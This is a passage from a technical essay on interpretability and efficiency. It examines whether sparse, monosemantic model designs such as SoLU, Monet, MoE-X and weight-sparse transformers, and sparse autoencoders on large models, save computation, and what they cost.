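The designers' stated reasons make this unlikely. Dai's group wanted to reduce the computation that large models need and to stop experts from storing unrelated or duplicate knowledge. PEER was designed to address the fact that an ordinary feed-forward layer takes more computation as it gets wider. Its paper cites the granularity formula as the reason to expect very small experts to work, and product key memory, from 2019, as the source of the search method. It also suggests that a model could keep learning by adding new experts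 and leaving old ones unchanged.

Neither paper cites any research on superposition. Both cite earlier interpretability research, including "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" (2022), which studied where transformers store facts. Damai Dai is the first author of that paper and DeepSeekMoE. But Dai and colleagues cite it to explain why their finished model did well on factual questions, and He's paper cites it as background on what feed-forward layers do. Researchers can use ideas without citing them, so this doesn't rule out an influence.

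### What this means for capability risk

If MoE models are becoming more monosemantic, interpretability research did not cause the accompanying efficiency gain. This is the favorable case for safety, because researchers would get models that are somewhat easier to understand without having told anyone how to build stronger ones.

The convergence could still raise the risk in future. Elhage's group predicted that MoE models would have less superposition, and a theory that correctly explains why a design works might also lead to a better one. But the evidence for the prediction comes mainly from toy models and from probes with serious selection problems. Superposition theory also supports the opposite prediction, so a designer could use it to justify either kind of expert. Lasy and colleagues argue from it that a router should send unrelated features to the same expert, because features that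 rarely occur together rarely interfere.

Splitting experts further may also bring little gain. Under Krajewski's formula, going from G = 16 to infinitely small experts would help only as much as increasing the parameter count by 22 percent. The gains from better routing among existing experts are limited too. Dai's group compared a 2-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model with a dense model that had the same number of expert parameters but used all of them on every token. The DeepSeekMoE model's loss was 1.808 and the dense model's was 1.806. The dense model approximates the best that any router could do with those parameters, so better routing could improve a model of that size very little. These limits don't apply to storing more parameters and using a smaller share of them, which engineers are already doing.

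Interpretability might help more by finding faults in training. Developers usually add a penalty that makes the router spread tokens evenly across experts. Lasy's group point out that a small batch of text covers few subjects, so the penalty can push closely related tokens to different experts. Sparse autoencoders could show designers where this happens. Correcting the problem would make models more efficient only if experts with related features predict text better, but the group's argument about interference suggests that such experts would predict it worse.

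## What it costs to build models that are sparse and interpretable by design

Several research groups have built the kinds of models that superposition theory suggests, with wider layers, fewer active neurons or far fewer connections. If superposition wastes computation, these models should reach a lower loss than ordinary ones with the same amount of computation. So far they have roughly matched ordinary models at best, and the design whose inner workings are easiest to trace needs by far the most computation.

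### Softmax linear units

Shortly before the toy-model paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce superposition by changing one function in the transformer. Many transformers used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. The group replaced it with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. Softmax turns the list into shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest entries. SoLU multiplies each entry by its share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones.

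Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature that puts 4 on one neuron and 0 on the others gets a share of 0.95 on that neuron, so its value there falls only to 3.8. A feature that puts 2 on each neuron also has length 4, but each share is only ¼, so each value falls to 0.5 and the length falls to 1. Training therefore favors features that line up with single neurons.

On its own, SoLU made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and larger models lost more performance. By that measure, a developer would need 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters to match an ordinary model.

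The researchers removed this penalty by following SoLU with a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size. The new models ranged from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Training slowed by less than 1 percent. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that a person could make sense of within a minute or two rose from about 35 to 60 percent. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33 to 42 percent.

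But the LayerNorm may have restored superposition by enlarging the vectors that SoLU had shrunk. To check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples of activations from a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The researcher knew whether each example came from before or after the LayerNorm, so the sorting could have been biased, but the difference was large.

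Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to see but probably hides others. They later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability because it was based only on the text that activated a neuron most strongly.

The performance results are more useful for judging efficiency. Suppressing superposition hurt performance, which recovered when the network could apparently use superposition again. The LayerNorm may also have helped by stabilizing training, which was the original reason for adding it. Still, the result fits the FLOP argument, under which superposition should help in a dense layer with a fixed number of neurons. Testing whether dedicated neurons are better requires a design with many more neurons but no matching increase in arithmetic.

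### Monet

PEER, the design with a million single-neuron experts, supplies the extra neurons but needs a lot of memory. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a million such experts need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with a 2,048-dimensional stream. Using them throughout a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would add 103 billion parameters.

Monet has 262,144 experts in each layer but builds them from a much smaller set of parts. Each layer has 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can join any second half, which gives 512² combinations. Leaving out the biases, the simpler of its two versions computes

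E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x)

where U_i is a first half, which reads the stream into a few neurons, V_j is a second half, which writes the result back, and σ is the nonlinear function. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model each expert has 16 neurons. Storing every expert separately would take about 17 billion weights per layer, but the shared halves take only 34 million, as many as an ordinary feed-forward layer with 8,192 neurons.

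This saves memory but does not reduce the amount of arithmetic. Sorting tokens by expert is impractical with so many possible experts, so Monet runs all 512 first halves on every token and multiplies the outputs of the unselected ones by zero. The layer does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary one, plus the routing.

Park and colleagues trained Monet and dense models similar to Meta's LLaMA on the same 100 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with results for the better version of Monet.

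| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Dense | Monet |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% |

When the prompts included five worked examples, the gap for the largest models grew to 1.7 points. The 1.4-billion-parameter Monet also used 8 percent more FLOPs than its dense counterpart, and the increase was that small only because the model reused each routing decision for four layers. With separate routing in every layer, the increase was 29 percent and the model scored about the same.

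Monet performs slightly worse than an ordinary model and needs slightly more computing resources, but people can remove knowledge from it by switching off experts. When the researchers switched off the Python experts in a version trained on code, it completed one Python function with shell commands for starting a web server.

### MoE-X

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, began with small transformers trained on records of chess games. Chess makes interpretability easier to measure because researchers know the true position of every piece. The team took a set of facts about the board, found the neuron that best detected each one, and averaged those neurons' F1 scores into a measure called coverage. Making the feed-forward layers four times as wide raised coverage to 0.53. Adding a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the narrower model gave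 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer is mathematically the same as one very wide layer containing the neurons of all the experts, each multiplied by its expert's routing weight. That weight is zero for unselected experts, so their neurons become zero too. The MoE-X design also makes the selected experts sparse. It uses ReLU instead of GeLU inside each expert, which reduced the average number of nonzero neurons from about 4,091 to 166 out of 4,096. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain in sparsity, because GeLU leaves many neurons close to zero but not exactly zero.

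MoE-X also has a router that prefers the experts with the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the count. It treats the weights in each expert as random draws from normal distributions. For a given token, the inputs to that expert's neurons then also follow a normal distribution, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the expected share of active neurons is

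Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. If μ/σ is −1 for one expert and −2 for another, the shares are 16 and 2.3 percent. With 2,048 neurons in each expert, that means about 325 active neurons in the first and 47 in the second, so the router prefers the second.

The group compared chess models with equal numbers of active parameters. "Reconstruction" in the table measures how well someone can rebuild the board from the neurons.

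| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, GEGLU (a gated layer) | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (simpler version) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are nearly equal, and the model with the worst coverage has the lowest loss. MoE-X stored four times as many feed-forward neurons as the dense GeLU model, but its loss was only 0.002 lower. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, so the comparison does not control for total training computation.

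Most of the improvement in interpretability came from simple choices. An ordinary MoE scored well above the dense models, and switching its experts to ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router added only another 0.011. SoLU, Monet and PEER all scored below the ordinary dense model on both measures, though this was a single test on chess. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts cannot work independently because their routing scores share parts.

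On one dataset of ordinary text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2, but it used 180 million active parameters and GPT-2 used 124 million. The medium version also beat its GPT-2 counterpart, with 57 percent more active parameters. An ordinary MoE is a fairer comparison because it had the same number of active parameters as MoE-X. The ordinary MoE had the lower perplexity in five of eight comparisons, which covered two model sizes and four datasets. MoE-X therefore performs about as well as an ordinary MoE, but the experiments do not show that its extra sparsity makes it more efficient.

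Sparse units can also encode concepts in combinations, which is a less visible form of superposition. The blog post *Interpretable by Construction* describes an attempt to build on PEER and Monet with pools of tiny experts, so far in models of under 1 billion parameters. A reader replied with a hypothetical example in which two experts represent "dog" when only the first is active, "cat" when only the second is active, and "bird" when both are. Few experts are active at once, but neither of the two has a single meaning. Training to reduce prediction loss can favor such codes because they fit more concepts into the same number of experts.

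### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons so that each neuron could read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. This makes it hard for the network to spread one concept across many dimensions. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

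The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that can do the task while every other unit is fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models with the same overall loss.

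The circuit for closing a string has only 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports that an automated method could explain 17 to 35 percent of the individual nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 percent in two dense ones.

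Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and inference. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple, and even in small models some concepts remained spread over several units. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hope to understand sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and then look for the same mechanisms in dense ones.

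One of their results does support the optimistic view. When they made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its loss and its circuits improved. Kong's group had found a similar benefit in much smaller networks. If zeros took no time or memory, a developer could get a better model by spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

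A small circuit is useful only if the model relies on it. Gao's group checked that removing a circuit's units badly hurt performance on its task. But freezing all the other units at their averages is a lenient test. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant unit's value with its value on random other text. The group found this test much harder to pass in early experiments and acknowledged that their circuits are not fully faithful.

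A later replication on simple English sentences gave more specific reasons for doubt. In one experiment, the circuit had to complete a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense task, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 units.

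Another experiment used sentences that named two people and ended in a pronoun for the first. The search for circuits used only sentences in which one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by identifying the first person's gender or, as a shortcut, by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the shortcut, but many of the circuits got almost all of those sentences wrong.

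The replication confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the advantage was smaller and less consistent on one of its three tasks. The problem is in the search for circuits, and weight-sparse training may still make models easier to understand. But because a measured circuit can be much simpler than what the model does, the 16-fold figure is less certain.

### Why scattered zeros save so little time

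Much of the extra computation in weight-sparse models is multiplication by zero. Avoiding it is difficult because of how AI chips multiply matrices. An Nvidia H100 works on large matrices in rectangular blocks called tiles:

1. The chip copies a tile from each matrix out of its main memory into a small, fast memory.
2. Tensor cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication, multiply the two tiles.
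3. The chip adds up the results from successive tiles and writes the total back to main memory.

Tiling is fast because the chip reuses each number it fetches. Multiplying two 128 × 128 tiles takes about 2.1 million multiplications but involves only 32,768 numbers, so the chip uses each number 128 times.

A tile of that size from a weight matrix holds 16,384 weights. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a tile contains about 16 of them on average. If they are scattered at random, the chance that a tile contains none is about 1 in 13 million, so the chip can almost never skip a whole tile. It must either multiply tiles that are almost all zeros or fetch the nonzero weights one by one, without using the tensor cores.

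That second option is much slower per operation. An H100 can do about 989 trillion FLOPs per second with its tensor cores and about 60 trillion without them. Suppose a dense multiplication takes F trillion FLOPs, and a fraction p of the weights are nonzero. The dense method takes F/989 seconds and the sparse one takes pF/60 seconds, so they are equally fast when

p = 60/989 ≈ 0.06

Under ideal conditions, skipping the zeros saves time only if fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the sparse method was faster only below 1 percent. The table shows what each break-even point implies if the sparse method's running time is proportional to the number of nonzero weights.

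| Nonzero weights | Reduction in FLOPs | Ideal speedup | Speedup with break-even at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10× | 0.6× (slower) | 0.1× (slower) |
| 1% | 100× | 6× | 1× |
| 0.1% | 1,000× | 61× | 10× |

The sparse model must also store the position of each nonzero weight. When 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, even the most compact code needs about 11 bits per position, on top of the typical 16 bits for the weight itself.

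Training is even harder to speed up. It involves three multiplications of about equal size for each weight matrix: one to make the prediction, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how to change the weights. The first two use the sparse weights, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. It produces an adjustment for every weight, including the zeros, because the method uses those adjustments to decide which weights should become nonzero. Even if the first two multiplications took no time, training would be only about three times as fast.

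Better software could make these models more efficient to train. The researchers did not use sparse multiplication during training, and they suggest updating which weights are nonzero less often, or approximating that choice. New chips would help too, but the researchers argue that no chip could process scattered weights as efficiently as dense ones. It would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which would leave less space for arithmetic circuits.

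### Zeros in regular patterns

Chips can save more time when the zeros follow a pattern. In 2:4 sparsity, at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The tensor cores have a mode for this pattern that can at most double their speed. Gao's group tried this mode and got some improvement, mostly when 1 to 50 percent of the weights were nonzero, but generally less than a doubling. A matrix with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 also has far more zeros than a 2:4 pattern can use.

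Mixture-of-experts models use a much coarser pattern. Nearly all the weights inside an expert are nonzero, so the chip can multiply them in full tiles, and it skips the unselected experts. A model that runs 8 of 384 equal experts uses 2.1 percent of its expert weights for each token, and ideally the arithmetic takes 2.1 percent as long as running every expert. If the same 2.1 percent of weights were scattered through the matrices, the arithmetic would ideally take 34 percent as long, and in Gao's tests it would have been slower than dense multiplication.

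A zeroed weight is zero for every token, whereas an expert skipped for one token runs on others. Skipping experts saves time but does not limit how many connections each neuron has, so it does less to prevent a neuron from mixing concepts. Gao and colleagues suggest combining the two methods in a weight-sparse MoE. They expect this to help with both speed and interpretability but have not yet shown that it does.

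### Skipping neurons and looking up memories

Skipping inactive neurons is easier than skipping scattered weights, because each inactive neuron makes a whole row or column of weights unnecessary. But chips process many tokens together, and different tokens activate different neurons, so a neuron can be skipped for the whole group only if it is inactive on every token. In the model that Cetin's group trained without an L1 penalty, about 16 percent of a layer's neurons were active on an average token. If neurons were active independently, the chance that a given neuron was inactive on all of 128 tokens would be less than one in a billion. With the penalty, which left about 30 of 5,632 neurons active, the chance would be about 50 percent.

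This helps explain why even the sparser model ran only 19 percent faster. The speedup did not depend on knowing what any neuron represents, and the L1 penalty is a standard statistical tool much older than superposition research.

Very wide memory layers, such as product key memory and PEER, store each table entry as a row of consecutive numbers, which a chip can fetch more efficiently than the same number of scattered weights. But the tables take up a lot of memory, and PEER's measured gains are in FLOPs, not running time.

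In both areas, interpretability researchers have mostly borrowed from work on efficiency. Yang and colleagues note that others had already studied sparse activations to save computation, but had paid less attention to interpretability. Monet's method of finding experts comes from product key memory, and its activation function, a squared ReLU, comes from a 2021 search for more efficient transformers.

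Interpretability research has also produced a few techniques that developers could use in other sparse models. Choosing the highest-scoring experts normally requires sorting, which is slow on AI chips. Monet instead estimates a cutoff from the scores in each batch, an idea that Park and colleagues adapted from BatchTopK, a method for training SAEs. They report that it shortened training without hurting performance. Gao and colleagues wrote a faster version of TopK for their weight-sparse models, which finds the cutoff by repeatedly narrowing a range. Both techniques select the largest values quickly, but neither relies on a theory of how networks store features.

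## How much sparse autoencoders lose and cost on large models

A developer could train an ordinary model and then fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to it, instead of building a sparse model from the start. If the SAE were accurate and needed little computation, it could replace part of the model or serve as a compressed copy of it. On large models, SAEs have so far lost too much information and needed too much computation for either use.

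### The GPT-4 result

The best-known figure comes from a 2024 paper on TopK SAEs by Gao and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even though the SAE scored 98.2 percent on the usual measure of fidelity.

That measure compares the SAE with the crudest possible replacement, a vector of zeros:

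fidelity = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the model's ordinary loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. For example, if L_model is 2 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) and L_zero is 12, the gap is 10 nats. An SAE with 98.2 percent fidelity leaves 1.8 percent of that gap, or 0.18 nats, so L_SAE is 2.18.

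An increase of 0.18 nats raises perplexity by 20 percent, which is a large difference between language models because loss falls so slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, about the exponent in early scaling laws, a model with a loss of 2.18 needs only 18 percent of the compute of one with a loss of 2. These numbers are invented, but an SAE can score 98.2 percent in this way and still lose the equivalent of most of the pretraining compute. Gao's group preferred the comparison with compute because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor SAE gets a high score.

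The 10 percent figure may make the SAE look better than it is, because it covers a single layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4, and texts of only 64 tokens. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that reconstruction error in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, rose with a token's position in the text, quickly at first and then more slowly.

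### A scaling law with a floor

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of SAEs on GPT-4. For n latents, of which k are active, it is

E(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second term, the irreducible error, does not contain n, so extra latents cannot reduce it. With 128 active latents the formula becomes

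E = 2.14/n^0.22 + 0.177

It gives the following errors:

| Latents | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 17 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

By this formula, an SAE with 17 million latents, 128 of them active at a time, would keep about three quarters of its error no matter how many latents were added. Doubling the number of active latents, k, lowers this remaining error by only about 6 percent. The formula applies only when k is far below the width of the residual stream.

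The compute needed to train an SAE grows faster than its number of latents, n. On GPT-4, the amount of text needed to train one fully grew roughly as n^0.65, and the arithmetic per token grows in proportion to n, so ten times as many latents take about 45 times as much training compute. With k fixed at 32, SAEs trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and each increase in width helped less.

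Early large SAEs also wasted much of their width on dead latents, which Gao's group defines as latents that have not activated on any of the last 10 million tokens. In the 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, only 12 million latents were alive. In some tests by Gao's group, up to 90 percent of latents died without countermeasures. A dead latent takes as much encoding arithmetic as a live one but contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

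Two changes reduced the share of dead latents to 7 percent in the 16-million-latent SAE. The researchers initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent began by responding to the same direction that it writes. They also added a loss term that trains the dead latents to predict the error the live ones leave. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents a set of SAEs for Alibaba's open Qwen models, used the same loss term and reports negligible numbers of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs. Dead latents were mostly a training problem with a practical solution, but the floor in the scaling law has been harder to remove.

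### The arithmetic of running an SAE

A model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional stream takes about 14 billion FLOPs to process one token. An SAE with a million latents on one of those layers has 4.1 billion encoder weights, so encoding a token takes about 8.2 billion FLOPs, or 59 percent as many as running the whole model. Encoding all 32 layers takes 19 times as many as running the model. Decoding takes far less arithmetic, because with 100 active latents it only involves adding up 100 vectors. But both the encoder and decoder matrices have to be stored, and for one layer they hold 8.2 billion weights, more than the model.

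Narrower SAEs need less compute. *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for every layer of seven models, each with far fewer latents than the GPT-4 SAE. The table shows what it takes to run them on two of the largest models, one dense and one mixture-of-experts (MoE). It counts only the encoders and uses the widest SAEs available for each model.

| | Qwen3.5-27B (dense) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (MoE) |
|---|---|---|
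| Layers | 64 | 40 |
| Stream width | 5,120 | 2,048 |
| Latents per SAE | 82,000 | 131,000 |
| FLOPs per token, all SAEs | 54 billion | 21 billion |
| FLOPs per token, model | 54 billion | 6 billion |

Running every SAE doubles the arithmetic for the dense model and multiplies it by more than four for the MoE model. The increase is larger for the MoE model because it skips most of its weights on each token, while an SAE's encoder has to use all of its own. SAEs therefore add proportionally more arithmetic as language models become sparser.

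### What the large collections cost to train

Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. This took more than 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) estimates it at about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. For one position in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes. Storing them saved money because keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them with the language model.

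The next collection covered every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), this required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the previous collection, and training more than a trillion parameters. The widest SAEs have a million latents, but only at four layers of each model. At other layers, the maximum is about 256,000.

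Cross-layer transcoders are the type that needs the most parameters and computation, because each latent has an output vector for its own layer and every later one. A model with ℓ layers has ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2 pairs of reading and writing layers, which is 351 for a 26-layer model and 1,953 for a 62-layer one. In the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that both the parameters and the arithmetic would normally grow with the square of the number of layers. Software that skips inactive latents made the arithmetic grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the parameters still grew with the square. The team trained these transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

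Much of this work only has to be done once. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B increased the chat version's loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat version itself. Developers may therefore be able to reuse SAEs after fine-tuning a model. But training a complete set for a new model family still takes a lot of compute. In 2026, He, Wang and colleagues still called the training "highly resource-intensive" in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on every layer of the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but only on the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

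GPT-4 was one of the strongest commercial models when researchers trained an SAE on it, and Claude 3 Sonnet was the mid-sized model in its family. The Gemma and Qwen collections contain much narrower SAEs trained on much smaller models. They show that SAEs have become widely available, but not that SAEs have kept up with frontier models.

### Borrowing experts from language models

Most of an SAE's arithmetic goes into latents that end up at zero. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with the approach MoE layers use to avoid similar waste in language models. A Switch SAE divides its latents among several small expert SAEs, and a router sends each activation vector to only one of them.

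If the million latents in the 7-billion-parameter example were split into 64 equal experts, encoding a token at one layer would take about 130 million FLOPs instead of 8.2 billion. SAEs on all 32 layers would add about 29 percent to the model's arithmetic instead of multiplying it by 20, but they would still need just as much memory.

In tests on GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute. With equal numbers of latents, they did slightly worse, by a margin that shrank as the SAEs grew. Different experts have to learn copies of the same feature because features don't fall into groups that never occur together. Between 5 and 10 percent of the Switch SAEs' latents had a near-duplicate, compared with none in the TopK SAEs. Switch SAEs also worked better on the residual stream than on the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers.

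The method could make very wide SAEs practical, but the evidence comes almost entirely from one small model. The later Gemma and Qwen collections still use ordinary encoders. As with Monet and MoE-X, interpretability researchers borrowed the idea from efficiency research, so its success would not show that SAEs can improve the design of MoE models.

### Newer measurements

No later figure is directly comparable to the 10 percent one. For the two Gemma collections and the Qwen3 SAEs of He and colleagues, the reported figure is the raw increase in loss, which depends on the model, the text and the part of the network that the SAE replaces. In both Gemma collections, SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on attention or feed-forward outputs with a similar relative error. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because the stream carries everything the earlier layers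 have computed, while one layer's output is only a small part of it.

In Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, attention SAEs reduced performance the most. This may be partly because the Gemma SAEs read attention activations before the layer's final matrix, while the Qwen3 SAEs read them after it. The attention SAEs with 65,000 latents were also less consistent than those with 16,000. In the residual stream, the reconstructions preserved performance well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better after that. The Gemma 2 SAEs raised the loss least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because their training text was mainly English.

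*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) casts doubt on another common measure, the share of the variance in the activations that an SAE explains. Many language models produce "massive activations", extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions, which can put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models of up to 70 billion parameters. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside the main direction.

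If w is the main direction's share of the variance and U is an unexplained share, then

U_total = w·U_main + (1 − w)·U_rest

The SAEs reconstructed the main direction almost perfectly, so U_main was close to zero. The other directions together held only about 0.11 percent of the variance, and 33 percent of that is 0.04 percent of the total. The small remainder matters because it holds most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

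In the models they measured, the SAEs left 12 to 33 percent of this remaining variance unexplained. These SAEs were small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on only 5 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for the Gemma 2 SAEs, so larger ones would probably do better. The problem also doesn't affect every published score. In the first Gemma collection, the error outside the main direction was close to the total error, while in the second it was about twice the total. The GPT-4 results should be largely unaffected, because Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation vector to the same length before training.

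Delisle and Tan partly fixed this problem by removing the main direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterward. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, ordinary SAEs had used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the main one. The change reduced the harm to the language model from replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions by up to 44 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained share outside the main direction fell by a third, to about 22 percent. In the other models it fell by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent.

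Better encoders, fewer dead latents and corrections like this one have narrowed the gap at a given sparsity. But without a common measure, we cannot tell how much more of a frontier model's original performance a 2026 SAE would preserve than the GPT-4 SAE did.

### What the missing part consists of

SAEs may leave some error partly because they have too few latents. Mudide and colleagues note that the researchers who studied Claude 3 Sonnet trained 34 million latents and still estimated that orders of magnitude more features remained. But the floor in the scaling law, which is the error left after extrapolating to unlimited width, suggests that missing latents don't explain all of the error.

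Curved features could produce such a floor. Suppose an activation lies on a circle, as it does for days of the week in some models, and only one latent can be active at a time. With eight latents spaced evenly around the circle, the average squared error is about 5 percent of the squared radius, and with 16 it is 1.3 percent. Two active latents could reconstruct the circle exactly because it lies in a plane. But if a surface bends through more dimensions than there are active latents, some error remains.

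Adding latents reduces error more slowly when the surface has more dimensions. With one active latent, the distance between neighboring latents on a d-dimensional surface shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of latents, and the squared error shrinks as n^(−2/d). Doubling the number of latents cuts the squared error by 75 percent when d is 1, but by only 8 percent when d is 16.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this pattern in 844 SAEs from the first Gemma collection. For each layer, they measured how curved the set of activations was, how many dimensions it had locally, and how fast the SAEs' error fell with width. In the 9-billion-parameter model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93 percent of the variation in that rate between layers. Measures of geometry also predicted the rate in blocks of layers left out of the fit better than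 curves based on depth alone. This suggests that the link with curvature doesn't arise only because curvature changes steadily with depth.

To separate the two effects, Zaher's group trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, how fast the error fell depended mainly on the number of dimensions, and the error remaining in the widest SAE depended mainly on curvature. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error. These results are good evidence that curvature can cause an error floor, but more limited evidence that it causes the floor in language models, where the group could estimate it at only six layers.

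The error floor may not be strictly irreducible. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct any vector with one active latent by having a latent for every possible direction. Such an SAE would reveal nothing about the model's structure. A wider dictionary could in theory eventually remove the error, but by memorizing points on a curve instead of identifying features.

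Gao's group also suggested that part of the activations might be unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress. Losing that noise would do no harm if it didn't affect the model's output. But Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAE reconstructions raised a model's loss several times as much as random changes of the same size, so the errors can't consist only of harmless noise.

SAEs can also get feature strengths wrong even when every feature is a single direction. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features of strength 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 in two dimensions. The first feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. The 1.0 and 0.8 mostly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the correct directions outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2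 and 0, which understates the strongest feature and misses the third.

The SAE's reconstruction in this example is (0.5, 0.2), so its error is zero even though two of its three readings are wrong. A designer who uses an SAE as a measuring instrument therefore needs more than a low reconstruction error. The wrong readings are partly due to the original cancellation, since the model's later layers receive only the same two numbers. Cui and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how features overlap, an SAE recovers all the features when they are so rare that two are almost never active at once.

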